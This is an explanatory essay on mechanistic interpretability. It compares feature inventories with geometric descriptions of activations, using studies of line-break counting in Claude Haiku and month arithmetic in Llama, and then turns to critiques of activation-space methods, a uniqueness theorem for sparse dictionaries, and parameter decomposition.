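The same researchers averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance in these averages, which lie in order along a twisting curve. The ten features each cover part of this curve, with two or three neighbouring features active at most points. Combining the active features reproduces the averages closely, though the reconstructed curve has slight kinks near the features' directions.

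Representing the count along a straight line would have two drawbacks, even though a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to predict the count) predicts it well, with an R² of 0.985. Keeping 150 positions clearly apart on a line would require very long vectors for the high counts, which transformers handle badly. A line would also make it hard to compare the count with the width, because the product of two positions on a line keeps growing instead of peaking where they match.

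Attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, compare the count c with the width w. In each head, one matrix turns the current token's activation into a query, and another turns each earlier token's activation into a key. The head copies most from the token whose key has the largest dot product with the query. Here the query carries c, and the key on the previous line break carries w.

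A circle shows how this can work. If the count lies at the angle a·c and the width at a·w, their dot product is cos(a(c − w)), which is largest when the line is exactly full. If the head's matrices also rotate the count by a·e, the dot product becomes

cos(a(c + e − w)),

which is largest when e characters remain. The same rotation works for any width.

One circle isn't precise enough. If it turns once every 200 characters, an error of one character lowers the dot product only from 1 to 0.9995. If it turns once every ten characters, the same error lowers it to 0.81, but the peak repeats every ten characters. Combining circles of different speeds gives one sharp peak but requires more dimensions. Haiku's curve is close to such a combination, since sine and cosine waves explained at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the best possible set of the same number of directions. Gurnee and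 colleagues point out that most twisting curves would not work, because no linear map slides them along themselves.

In the ordinary activations, the directions for a count and for the equal width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After one of these heads applies its matrices, each count's direction aligns best with that of a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity of almost 1. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

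One head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left before the line break as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Each head's output varies almost along a single line. The sum of the outputs traces a curve that spreads out the possible character counts, and a plane captures 92 per cent of its variance.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, the boundary the researchers derived from averages reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a place with a true line break above one without 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word.

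| Step | In terms of features | In terms of geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters | Ten features, each for a range of counts | One curve in six dimensions |
| Compare with the width | Connections between count features and width features | A rotation in each head, with its own offset |
| Represent the space left | Features for different distances to the edge | A curve that lies mostly in a plane |
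| Decide whether to break | Features for words that are too long or just fit | A flat boundary |

Producing the count was the most complicated part. Several heads in the first layer read from the last line break while the line is short, then spread their attention over recent tokens. One of them writes a count of about 5 to 20 while it reads from the line break. After that, it writes about 40, adjusted up if the recent tokens are long and down if they are short. Five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head adds something close to a straight ray, and the curve exists only in their sum. Listing the heads one at a time would therefore not reveal it.

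### Changing the count and misleading it

To check that the model uses the six-dimensional space, the researchers set the activations in it to zero at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum prompt, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a break. Altering the plane for the remaining characters had similar effects.

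The researchers then looked for text that would make the model miscount. On a wider range of documents, some of the counting heads also read from the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to source code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. When the researchers tried 180 two-character strings, most left the break as the most likely output, but a few, mainly those associated with code, disrupted the prediction badly. The drop in probability correlated with how much a string drew the heads' attention away from the line breaks.

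This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the researchers predicted an error on unusual input from what the heads do on other input. It is also a problem for feature inventories, because someone with a perfect list of the ten count features could still fail to expect "@@" to interfere. The error depends on which tokens the heads attend to.

### What each description leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as views of the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the activities of the ten features fully describe the count, and so does a position on the curve. The feature description is longer. If a head connected ten count features to ten width features, there could be a hundred connections to list, whereas the geometric description needs one rotation. The researchers call this extra length a "complexity tax". They still consider a true feature description a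 success, because dictionary learning can find one automatically.

The geometric description is shorter but harder to obtain. It requires a known quantity whose values can be ordered, and a lot of researchers' time. The study used only features to explain how the model chooses the word "aluminum". Geometry therefore shortens some steps of the explanation but cannot yet replace features throughout.

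The features were also more stable than the circle in the previous section would suggest. Three dictionaries of different sizes produced count features with very similar ranges, and the researchers call this way of dividing the curve "in some sense canonical". They suspect it is stable because the start of the line provides a fixed point, which a circle lacks. For this curve, the result counts against the worry of Michaud and colleagues that larger dictionaries would divide a curve ever more finely. But some splitting did occur, since three features covered about the same range of counts and differed in how they responded to the line's width. The list therefore still has some arbitrary divisions.

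Neither description fully explains even this narrow behaviour. The researchers did not work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, handles uncertainty about the count, responds when the width changes within a document, or deals with words made of several tokens.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) extends the central idea of the Haiku analysis to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was given the task of writing a sentence with a set number of words. Three attention heads compare the current position with the target length, and the two quantities lie on curves that align in the same way as in Haiku. The same heads help the model end DNA sequences and format tables of text.

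### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same family, answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate six steps from August around the circle of months, although small networks trained only on modular addition do use circles in a related way.

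They located the addition with distributed alignment search. In this method, the researcher names a variable, such as the starting month, and trains a small set of directions to carry it. The researcher then tests the directions by copying the part of the activation along them from one prompt into another. If the directions carry the month, copying that part from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

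Copying the month or the offset just before layer 18's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, had the predicted effect more than 95 per cent of the time. Copying the month just after this MLP succeeded less often, by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs. However, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the resulting month at that token until layers 22 to 25.

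To see what the MLP had produced, the researchers copied its result into a plain addition prompt. If the model computes an ordinary sum for "six months after August", the addition prompt should then output 14 (8 + 6). Across the months prompts, the output was the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it was never a month. Two prompts with the answer March could produce 3 and 15, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. Copying in the other direction, from sums into prompts about months, weekdays or hours, was at least 40 per cent accurate.

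The model also places the sum on circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A number n has the angle 360° × n/T on the circle with period T. For 22, this gives 36° when T is 20, 72° when T is 10, and 144° when T is 5. Since 100 is a multiple of every period, 14 and 114 have the same position on each of the six circles, which fits the errors of exactly 100.

Only 28 of the MLP's neurons, about 0.2 per cent, do most of the addition. They fall into groups that correspond to the circles. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. When the task involves months, days or hours, about 17 of the 28 use one reading for the starting value and the other for the offset. In one such neuron, one reading responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the offset leaves a remainder of one after division by five. Each neuron pushes the activation in its own fixed direction,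 and the pushes within a group add up to the correct angle on that group's circle.

Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it only to 86 per cent. Most of this smaller loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the list probably lacks some neurons for the longer periods.

The circles are clearly involved, but they may not account for the whole result. To change the answer by moving the activation around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their usual size. They also did not study how the model turns 14 into February. The detailed mechanism may be specific to this model.

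This is consistent with Engels and colleagues, who changed the model's answers by moving the day around its circle in early layers. The circle can encode the day or month in the question while the model does the addition elsewhere, using other circles. An inventory that listed "circle of months" would therefore be correct but could still mislead readers about how the model calculates.

### Steering along the curve

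In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether a model's output depends on the shape of its representations. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and worked mostly in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along this curve or in a straight line, and recorded the output probabilities.

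The straight line and the curve can be far apart. If the weekdays lay evenly on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. The route along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. In the experiment, steering along the curve moved probability from each day to the next. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes raised the probability of words that are not days.

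The researchers measured how unusual these outputs were. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model produces without intervention, and computed the distance from each steered output p to the nearest point q on that curve:

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Averaged along the route, the distances were as follows.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
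|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. But some of this advantage is built into the design, because the curve runs through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and those activations should produce the usual outputs for those days.

A more informative test worked in the opposite direction. The researchers took a route through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the location of the activation curve. The activation paths they found matched that curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for straight lines. The search covered only 32 dimensions in which the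 task's activations vary strongly, which may have made a match easier to find.

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that the geometry of the activations did not have to match that of the outputs. Their match is evidence that the shape of the activations affects the output. It is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because layer 28 comes ten layers after the addition that Feucht and colleagues found, and by then the model is representing an answer it has already worked out. Wurgaft and colleagues leave steering intermediate quantities to future work.

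The same approach worked on a two-dimensional example. The researchers gave a model sequences of words that followed a path on an invented 5 × 5 grid. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the position on that axis and left the other nearly unchanged.

### When a better shape is not enough

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether correcting a shape corrects the answer, as it should if the shape contains everything that matters. They studied month arithmetic and line breaking in Llama 3.1 8B, and first confirmed that the model has a counting curve like Haiku's. Three dimensions accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance among the average activations for each count. Removing them made the line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect.

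The researchers then trained small additions to the model's weights to bring the activations closer to ideal circles or an ideal helix. This training never used the correct answers. Accuracy on months rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, close to the 71.9 per cent reached by training on the answers. For line breaks, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, although training on the correct breaks reduced it to 4.6.

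But copying only the improved shapes into the original model hardly helped. Accuracy on months rose from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, no better than after copying a random set of dimensions, and the line-break error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. For months, copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain, so the training must have changed something important outside the circles. The circles and the helix are part of how these models work, but describing only them leaves out whatever produced most of the improvement.

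### Data structures and operations

The line-breaking study supports Goodfire's view that nobody can fully explain a network's computation without knowing its data structures, meaning its representations. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without features and made little progress. They did not know that they had to separate the character count from the line width, or that the model represents the width only on line-break tokens. They also looked for the quantities along single straight directions. Similarly, the firing patterns of the 28 neurons in Llama make sense only to someone who knows about the circles with periods of 5 and 10.

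A catalogue of shapes leaves out what the model does with them. The rotation in Haiku comes from the attention heads' matrices, and a different matrix would compare the same two curves differently. In Llama, the obvious reading of the months circle was wrong, and researchers learned this only by copying activations between prompts. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) accurately describes the addition module as a mechanism that operates over manifolds, but the researchers had to find the operation separately from the manifolds.

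A catalogue would also need a way to find shapes nobody is looking for. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the days and ages before they fitted any curve, and list this as a limitation. Feucht and colleagues named the starting value, the offset and the answer before they searched for directions. Todd and colleagues began from published accounts of both tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues depended less on prior choices, because their dictionary contained relevant features that they hadn't had to specify in advance. But dozens of these features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on texts with controlled widths. To draw the curve, they had to average the activations by character count, so they already needed to know that the count was the right quantity. Dunefsky and colleagues went further by using the output of their three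 heads to search ordinary text for other tasks that involve counting down. That search can find new uses of a known mechanism, but it can't find new mechanisms.

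## A thousand animals and fifty attributes: circuits that read the same activations differently

The line-breaking and month studies each looked at one computation, so it made sense to ask which description of the activations that computation used. That question may have no single answer when several circuits use the same activations in different ways. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, devised a thought experiment in which this happens even though every feature is an ordinary direction.

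### The thought experiment

Suppose a language model has a direction for each of a thousand animals, and all of these directions lie in a space of only fifty dimensions. Fifty other directions span the same space, and they stand for attributes such as size, furriness and length of tail. Every animal is then a particular combination of attributes, and there are two ways to write the activation:

a = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀ = s₁g₁ + … + s₅₀g₅₀

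Here the f's are the animal directions and the g's are the attribute directions. On any given text, almost all the animal strengths c are zero, while most of the attribute strengths s are nonzero.

Suppose the elephant direction and the fifty attribute directions all have length 1, and the attribute directions are perpendicular to each other. If the elephant direction contains every attribute in the same amount, positive or negative, each amount has size 1/√50, or about 0.14. A mention of an elephant is then a single 1 in the animal description and fifty numbers of size 0.14 in the attribute description.

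Some circuits in the model use the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Other circuits use the attribute directions. For example, a circuit might use the furriness direction to infer that an animal in the room could cause trouble for people with allergies. The size direction might also represent the size of houses and economies. If a researcher draws a graph of the model with one node per animal, the elephant circuit has one connection, but the size circuit has a thousand small ones. If the graph has one node per attribute, the size circuit has one connection and the elephant circuit has fifty.

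If there is one circuit for each animal and one for each attribute, the totals are as follows.

| Nodes in the graph | Connections to 1,000 animal circuits | Connections to 50 attribute circuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| Attributes | 50,000 | 50 | 50,050 |
| Whichever suits each circuit | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |

Putting all 1,050 directions into one dictionary does not help. Ideally, each direction would have the strength that its circuit reads, which is 1 for "elephant" and 0.14 for "size". But the animal terms add up to the whole activation a, and so do the attribute terms, so together they give 2a. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but the elephant circuit then seems to get half of its input from the elephant node and half from the fifty attribute nodes, which contribute 0.01 each. Every other circuit similarly seems to mix animal and attribute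 inputs.

Bushnaq concludes that no basis of activation space matches the model's ontology, the set of elementary features its computations use. He uses "basis" loosely, to include dictionaries with more entries than dimensions.

### What the conclusion assumes

The thought experiment keeps most of the usual assumptions. The model has elementary features, each feature is a single number, and a circuit can read that number, at least roughly, by projecting the activation onto a direction. Bushnaq drops only the assumption that the activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its direction. Elhage and colleagues made this assumption in the formula they used to introduce superposition. It does not follow from the other assumptions, and the thought experiment violates it without using curved features.

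One objection is that "elephant" is only a name for a bundle of attributes, not a separate feature, so the dictionary should list only the fifty attributes. Bushnaq replies that the elephant direction is special because circuits depend on it, and that describing those circuits in terms of attributes makes them hard to recognise, much as describing a network neuron by neuron does. The model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction, which changes the elephant reading by only about 0.14. Bushnaq accepts that the model can't set all fifty attributes freely and still represent an elephant.

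A more realistic model might give each animal a label that is independent of its attributes. Bushnaq considers a space of a hundred dimensions, with fifty for attributes and fifty for random labels, and thinks the problem remains. It does if the fact circuits read the whole animal direction. But if they read only the labels, the problem disappears, because a dictionary of fifty attributes and a thousand labels gives exactly the numbers that both kinds of circuit use.

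There is some reason to expect the second. Suppose the label and the attributes each make up half of the direction's squared length. A circuit that reads the whole direction gets 1 for the right animal and typically about 0.1 for a wrong one. A circuit that reads only the label gets 0.71 for the right animal and still about 0.1 for a wrong one, so it separates the right animal from the wrong ones less well.

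The example therefore proves that a model could lack a single correct dictionary, but not that any real model does. Bushnaq guesses that such cases are very common, since he sees little reason why a model's many circuits would share a basis, but he reports no measurements.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that the same worry applies to any method that studies one layer's activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which help to explain the statistical patterns in a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. One could look for features of the activations by finding the description of the activations that takes the fewest bits. To look for features of the model, one would draw the whole model as a graph, with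 features as nodes, and choose the features that give the fewest connections and the clearest separation into modules. The essay lists four ways in which the two kinds of feature can differ.

1. **Unused patterns in the data.** Take a model that computes some function of two inputs, x and y. In the data, the pairs (x, y) always fall on a complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as unrelated. The curve will show up in the activations, and a researcher could easily mistake it for something the model knows. Real text is full of such regularities, and no model of finite size can use them all.

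2. **A different dictionary.** Suppose activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. A sparse autoencoder might cover it with 500 directions, each for a short segment. The model's later layers might use only 100 directions, spaced more widely along most of the curve but more closely on a few stretches that matter for the output. Nothing in the activations shows which stretches those are.

3. **Combined features.** The essay uses a smaller version of the coloured shapes, with two colours and two shapes. A sparse autoencoder will prefer the four combinations, such as "red square", even if later layers read colour and shape separately.

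4. **By-products of a calculation.** A network often needs several neurons to approximate one function. The essay's example is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space matters to the rest of the network, and neither a sparse autoencoder nor any other analysis of the activations alone is likely to pick it out.

A smaller version with three neurons makes the fourth problem easy to check. The neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). For x = 1, 2 and 3, their activations are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). If the next layer weights the neurons by 1, 2 and 2, it outputs 1, 4 and 9, the squares. If it weights them by 1, 1 and 1, it outputs 1, 3 and 6, the triangular numbers. The activations are identical in both networks, so no amount of activation data can show which function the network computes.

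In the three-neuron network, anyone can read the answer from the next layer's weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a larger case where this is much harder. A layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, so an average neuron takes part in twenty of them. The useful directions are hidden among many by-products. Each by-product is active on inputs related to some function, so it may look meaningful, and a researcher who read the labels might not notice anything wrong.

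### Replies to the argument

One of several objections from readers of the essay is that researchers can test whether the model uses a feature by changing it and watching the output. This addresses the first problem, because if the model doesn't use a curve, moving a point off it should have no effect that depends on the curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that such tests provide some evidence, but doubt that the tests can distinguish a feature the model uses from a nearby direction that has almost the same effect.

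Another objection is that the separate structure of colour and shape is present in the activations, so someone could design a method to find it. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this, and also that sparse autoencoders do not always favour combinations. If three colours and three shapes are active at once and each pairing counts as a combination, the combined list needs nine active entries and the separate list needs only six. But they point out that the model might use the combinations even then, perhaps because they are more convenient for its later layers, so finding the separate structure in the activations does not show which form the circuits read.

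A third reply is that several levels of description are useful. If a dictionary contains "red square" and "red circle" but not "red", adding the effects of the two entries gives the effect of "red". Someone who wants to know which concepts a model represents may not care how the model divides them. Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that the same defence would justify reading individual neurons, since every feature is also some combination of neurons. The reader replied that people can understand "red square" but usually can't understand a neuron.

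The reply holds for many practical uses, such as checking whether a concept is present. But enumerative safety also depends on tracing what a feature influences. In a graph whose features are animals, the circuit for size is spread over a thousand weak connections, so an auditor who ignored weak connections would miss it entirely.

One reader defended activations for a different reason, which also limits what an account of mechanisms can do. Someone who knows all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights could be harmless for one task and dangerous for another. Researchers therefore need data to understand what a mechanism means, even if they can't identify the mechanism from the data.

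When a reader suggested that their argument was not decisive, Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and said this was why the title has "may be doomed" and not "is doomed".

### A uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best recent case for an inventory. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that activations are sums of features and find that, under certain conditions, only one efficient list of those features exists.

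They define a dictionary by two numbers. Its size m is the number of directions on the list, and its description length k is the largest number that can be active on any input. The directions have length 1 and the strengths can't be negative. The directions must also satisfy

‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every list of strengths v with at most 2k non-zero entries, where B is the matrix of directions. This condition ensures that two different codes never produce the same activation, because the difference between two codes with k active entries has at most 2k.

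Peng and colleagues then postulate that some dictionary of size M and description length K reproduces the model's representation exactly. They call its entries atomic features. A rival dictionary counts as efficient if it meets any of these conditions:

- It has the same size and the same description length.
- It has a shorter description length.
- It is smaller, and its description length is less than 2K.

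The theorem also requires the inputs to be rich enough. For every choice of K atomic features, the strengths that occur with only those features active must not all lie in finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. If K = 2, for example, every pair of features must occur in infinitely many proportions. Given such inputs, the theorem states that any efficient dictionary that reproduces the representation exactly is the atomic one, apart from the order of its entries. No exact dictionary has a shorter description length than the atomic one, and any smaller exact dictionary needs at least twice as many active entries on some input.

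The case K = 2 shows why a rival of the same size must be identical. Features 1 and 2 span a plane. The rival covers every activation in that plane using pairs of its own directions, and since the activations don't fit into finitely many lines, one of those pairs must span the plane. Another pair must span the plane of features 1 and 3. The two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1, so the rival's two pairs must share that direction. The proof for smaller rivals is harder and uses Hall's theorem, which gives the conditions for pairing every member of one group with a different member of another.

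Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for "pavement-tree" would save space, but describing a tree alone would then take a second word for "without pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are better if each sometimes appears alone.

When K is 2 or more, no real model meets the richness condition exactly, because a limited input length allows only finitely many inputs, and finitely many activations always fit into finitely many lines. A feature that always occurs with another feature also violates the condition. If "potatoes" is never active without "food", one can subtract some of the food direction from the potato direction and raise the strength of "food" to compensate. This changes neither the sum nor the inputs on which each feature is active, so the directions are not unique.

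### Testing the theory on embedding models

A second theorem in the paper relaxes these requirements to cover dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct. It implies that they should still find the most common atomic features. A dictionary with m entries is certain to include any feature that is more frequent, by a constant factor, than all the features beyond the m-th most common combined. This guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to appear is proportional to √m, or about 360 times an unknown constant for a dictionary of 131,072 entries, though dictionaries recovered many more in simulations.

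The theory predicts that features in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

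For one model, 72.6 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries, and for the other model 69.4 per cent did. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched. For comparison, the share of matches with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, was usually close to zero and never above 15 per cent.

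They also predicted that general features would return after seeming to disappear. Researchers had often seen a broad feature in a small dictionary split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 entries, the broad feature for words beginning with "a" responded to 96 per cent of the words beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, it responded to only 24 per cent, because a separate "ab" entry responded to most of them instead. In the largest dictionary, it was back at 95 per cent, alongside a separate "ab" entry. The drop did not occur when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries as the largest, so the main cause may be too strict a limit on active entries.

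These results count against the view that dictionary entries are accidents of training. A similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be as much as 46 degrees apart, but a match that close almost never happens by chance in thousands of dimensions. The results are less helpful to someone who wants a complete list. About 3,000 directions from the dictionary of 4,096 entries persist, and their matches would make up only about 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. At least 41 per cent of directions also had no match when the training texts changed. The tests used the output vectors of embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of a model that writes text as the natural next step.

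Even dictionaries trained on the same kind of data can be expected to agree only under certain assumptions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists four conditions under which a dictionary trained on all the activations should match one trained on a random subset of them. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is close to what the uniqueness theorem is meant to establish.

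### Does the shortest description settle what the circuits use?

Even if all the conditions held exactly, the theorem would not solve Bushnaq's problem. Suppose that each text mentions one animal, so that M = 1,000 and K = 1. As long as no two animal directions are nearly parallel or opposite, the list of animals is the unique efficient dictionary. The attribute dictionary has only fifty entries, but describing one animal can require all fifty at once, far more than 2K, so it does not count as efficient. Negative amounts of an attribute would also rule it out. The theorem therefore correctly picks out the animals, even though the size circuit reads size, which is not an entry in the animal dictionary.

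The coloured shapes are a bigger problem for the feature inventory. If every object has one colour and one shape, always at the same strengths, the four combinations form an exact dictionary with K = 1. By the theorem, the atomic features are then "red square" and the other three combinations, even if every later layer reads colour and shape separately. Varying the strengths or showing colours without shapes could change this result, but changing the later layers could not, because the theorem takes only the activations as input.

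In practice, the atomic features might still usually be the ones that circuits use, because training might favour circuits that read sparse features, which are easy to separate from one another. But the stability that Peng and colleagues measured can't establish this, because a pattern in the data that the model doesn't use could be just as stable. They also found about 11,000 matching features between the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models, based on when the features were active. They take this as a sign that different models may share a set of basic concepts, but we would also expect these matches if the dictionaries were describing regularities in the texts.

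To find out which features a circuit uses, researchers have to look at the weights that read them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does part of this by measuring how closely dictionary directions align with the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. Because keys compete for a head's attention, the paper also compares scores across keys instead of relying on raw scores alone. Bushnaq would go further by starting with the weights, splitting them into simple circuits, and then listing the directions that each circuit reads and writes. In his example, this should recover both the thousand animals and the fifty attributes.

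## A 67-million-parameter language model split into parts of its weights

Bushnaq and his colleagues have developed parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts, of which the network needs only a few at a time. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a complete but small language model. A list of such parts would describe operations instead of representations, so it might avoid some of the problems with feature inventories.

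### Five features in two dimensions

The idea is easiest to check on a network whose mechanisms we already know. The toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition compresses its input x with a matrix W and then expands it again:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Suppose it has five input features and two hidden dimensions, and training has arranged the features' directions as a regular pentagon. Each column of W is then a vector of length 1 in one feature's direction.

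| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row of W | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second row of W | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

W is the sum of five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Each matrix has rank one, so it computes a single number from its input and outputs a vector along a fixed direction, scaled by that number. For example, the second matrix's output lies along (0.31, 0.95) and is proportional to the strength of feature 2.

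Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, can't find these five because it never returns more parts than the matrix's smaller dimension, which is two here. For the pentagon, the two parts can be the two rows of the table. The first row mixes all five features and the second mixes four. Both rows have the same singular value (1.58), so any rotation of the pair is an equally good answer.

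Now let feature 2 be active at strength 1. The hidden activation is (0.31, 0.95), so the network needs both of the parts from the singular value decomposition. Of the five column matrices, only the second contributes to the activation, because the others multiply their columns by zero. The dot products of the activation with the five directions are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. If b is −0.31 for every feature, the ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 2 and zero for the rest. (Slightly longer directions would bring the 0.69 back up to 1.)

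If we remove the other four column matrices, the dot products for features 1, 3, 4 and 5 become zero, the bias makes them negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero again, so the output is exactly the same. It also stays the same if we remove only two of the four, or shrink them by any fraction, because no dot product for an absent feature rises above 0.31.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) recovered one part per feature from a trained network of this kind, with only a small error. This confirms that the approach can handle superposition, but not that it improves on a feature inventory, because the network's mechanisms and features match one to one.

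### Masks and causal importance

For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the network's weights (parameter faithfulness).
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality).
3. Every set of parts that includes the needed ones gives the network's original output (mechanistic faithfulness).
4. Each part involves as little computation as possible (simplicity). Otherwise the whole network could count as a single part.

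The third requirement is the strictest. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one alone changes the output but removing both does not. Both would seem unneeded in a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together, but they are needed under the third requirement.

Training then works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Part c takes the dot product of the incoming activation with Vc and writes that amount along Uc. There may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is whatever the parts fail to cover.
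2. Give each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A value of 0 means that the part can go, and 1 means that it must stay. A second neural network predicts these values from the first network's activations. The importance of Δ is always 0.
3. Multiply each part by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 stays whole, while a part with g = 0 may shrink to any fraction of itself.
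4. Run the language model with the masked weights, and measure how far its predictions move from the original ones.
5. Adjust the parts and the second network to reduce a loss with five terms.

Two of those terms measure prediction error, one with random values of r and one with values an optimiser chose to maximise the error. Another term keeps Δ small. The importance term adds up |g|ᵖ over all parts and positions, which pushes towards using few parts. Without it, the second network could give every part an importance of 1 and make no errors.

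Bushnaq and colleagues added the fifth term because a rank-one part can still do two different things. They saw parts that seemed to do one thing when the dot product with V was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a part in two doesn't lower the importance term, so they added a penalty that grows slightly faster than a part's frequency of use. If a part is fully important at n positions in a batch, its penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). This gives about 9,970 for one part needed at 1,000 positions, and about 8,970 in total for two parts needed at 500 positions each. They say they are not confident this is the best measure of simplicity, and that nobody has a general one.

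### From attributions to an adversary

The method reached this form in three steps. The first version, from January 2025, used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered to the network's output, which is called attribution. It then kept the k highest-ranked parts and trained their sum to give the same output. Each part was as large as the whole network, so splitting a network of 28 million weights into ten thousand parts would have needed 280 billion numbers.

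Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three problems with this method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. First, it used too much memory. Second, k had to be chosen in advance, and only a narrow range of settings worked even on toy networks. Third, it relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's version, from June 2025, introduced rank-one parts, learned importance values and random masks. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a rank-one part takes 3,840 numbers, while a full-size part takes 2.4 million. A penalty on the importance values replaces k, and the masks directly test whether parts can be removed. The method recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network that the first version had handled, and in two harder ones where the first version had struggled.

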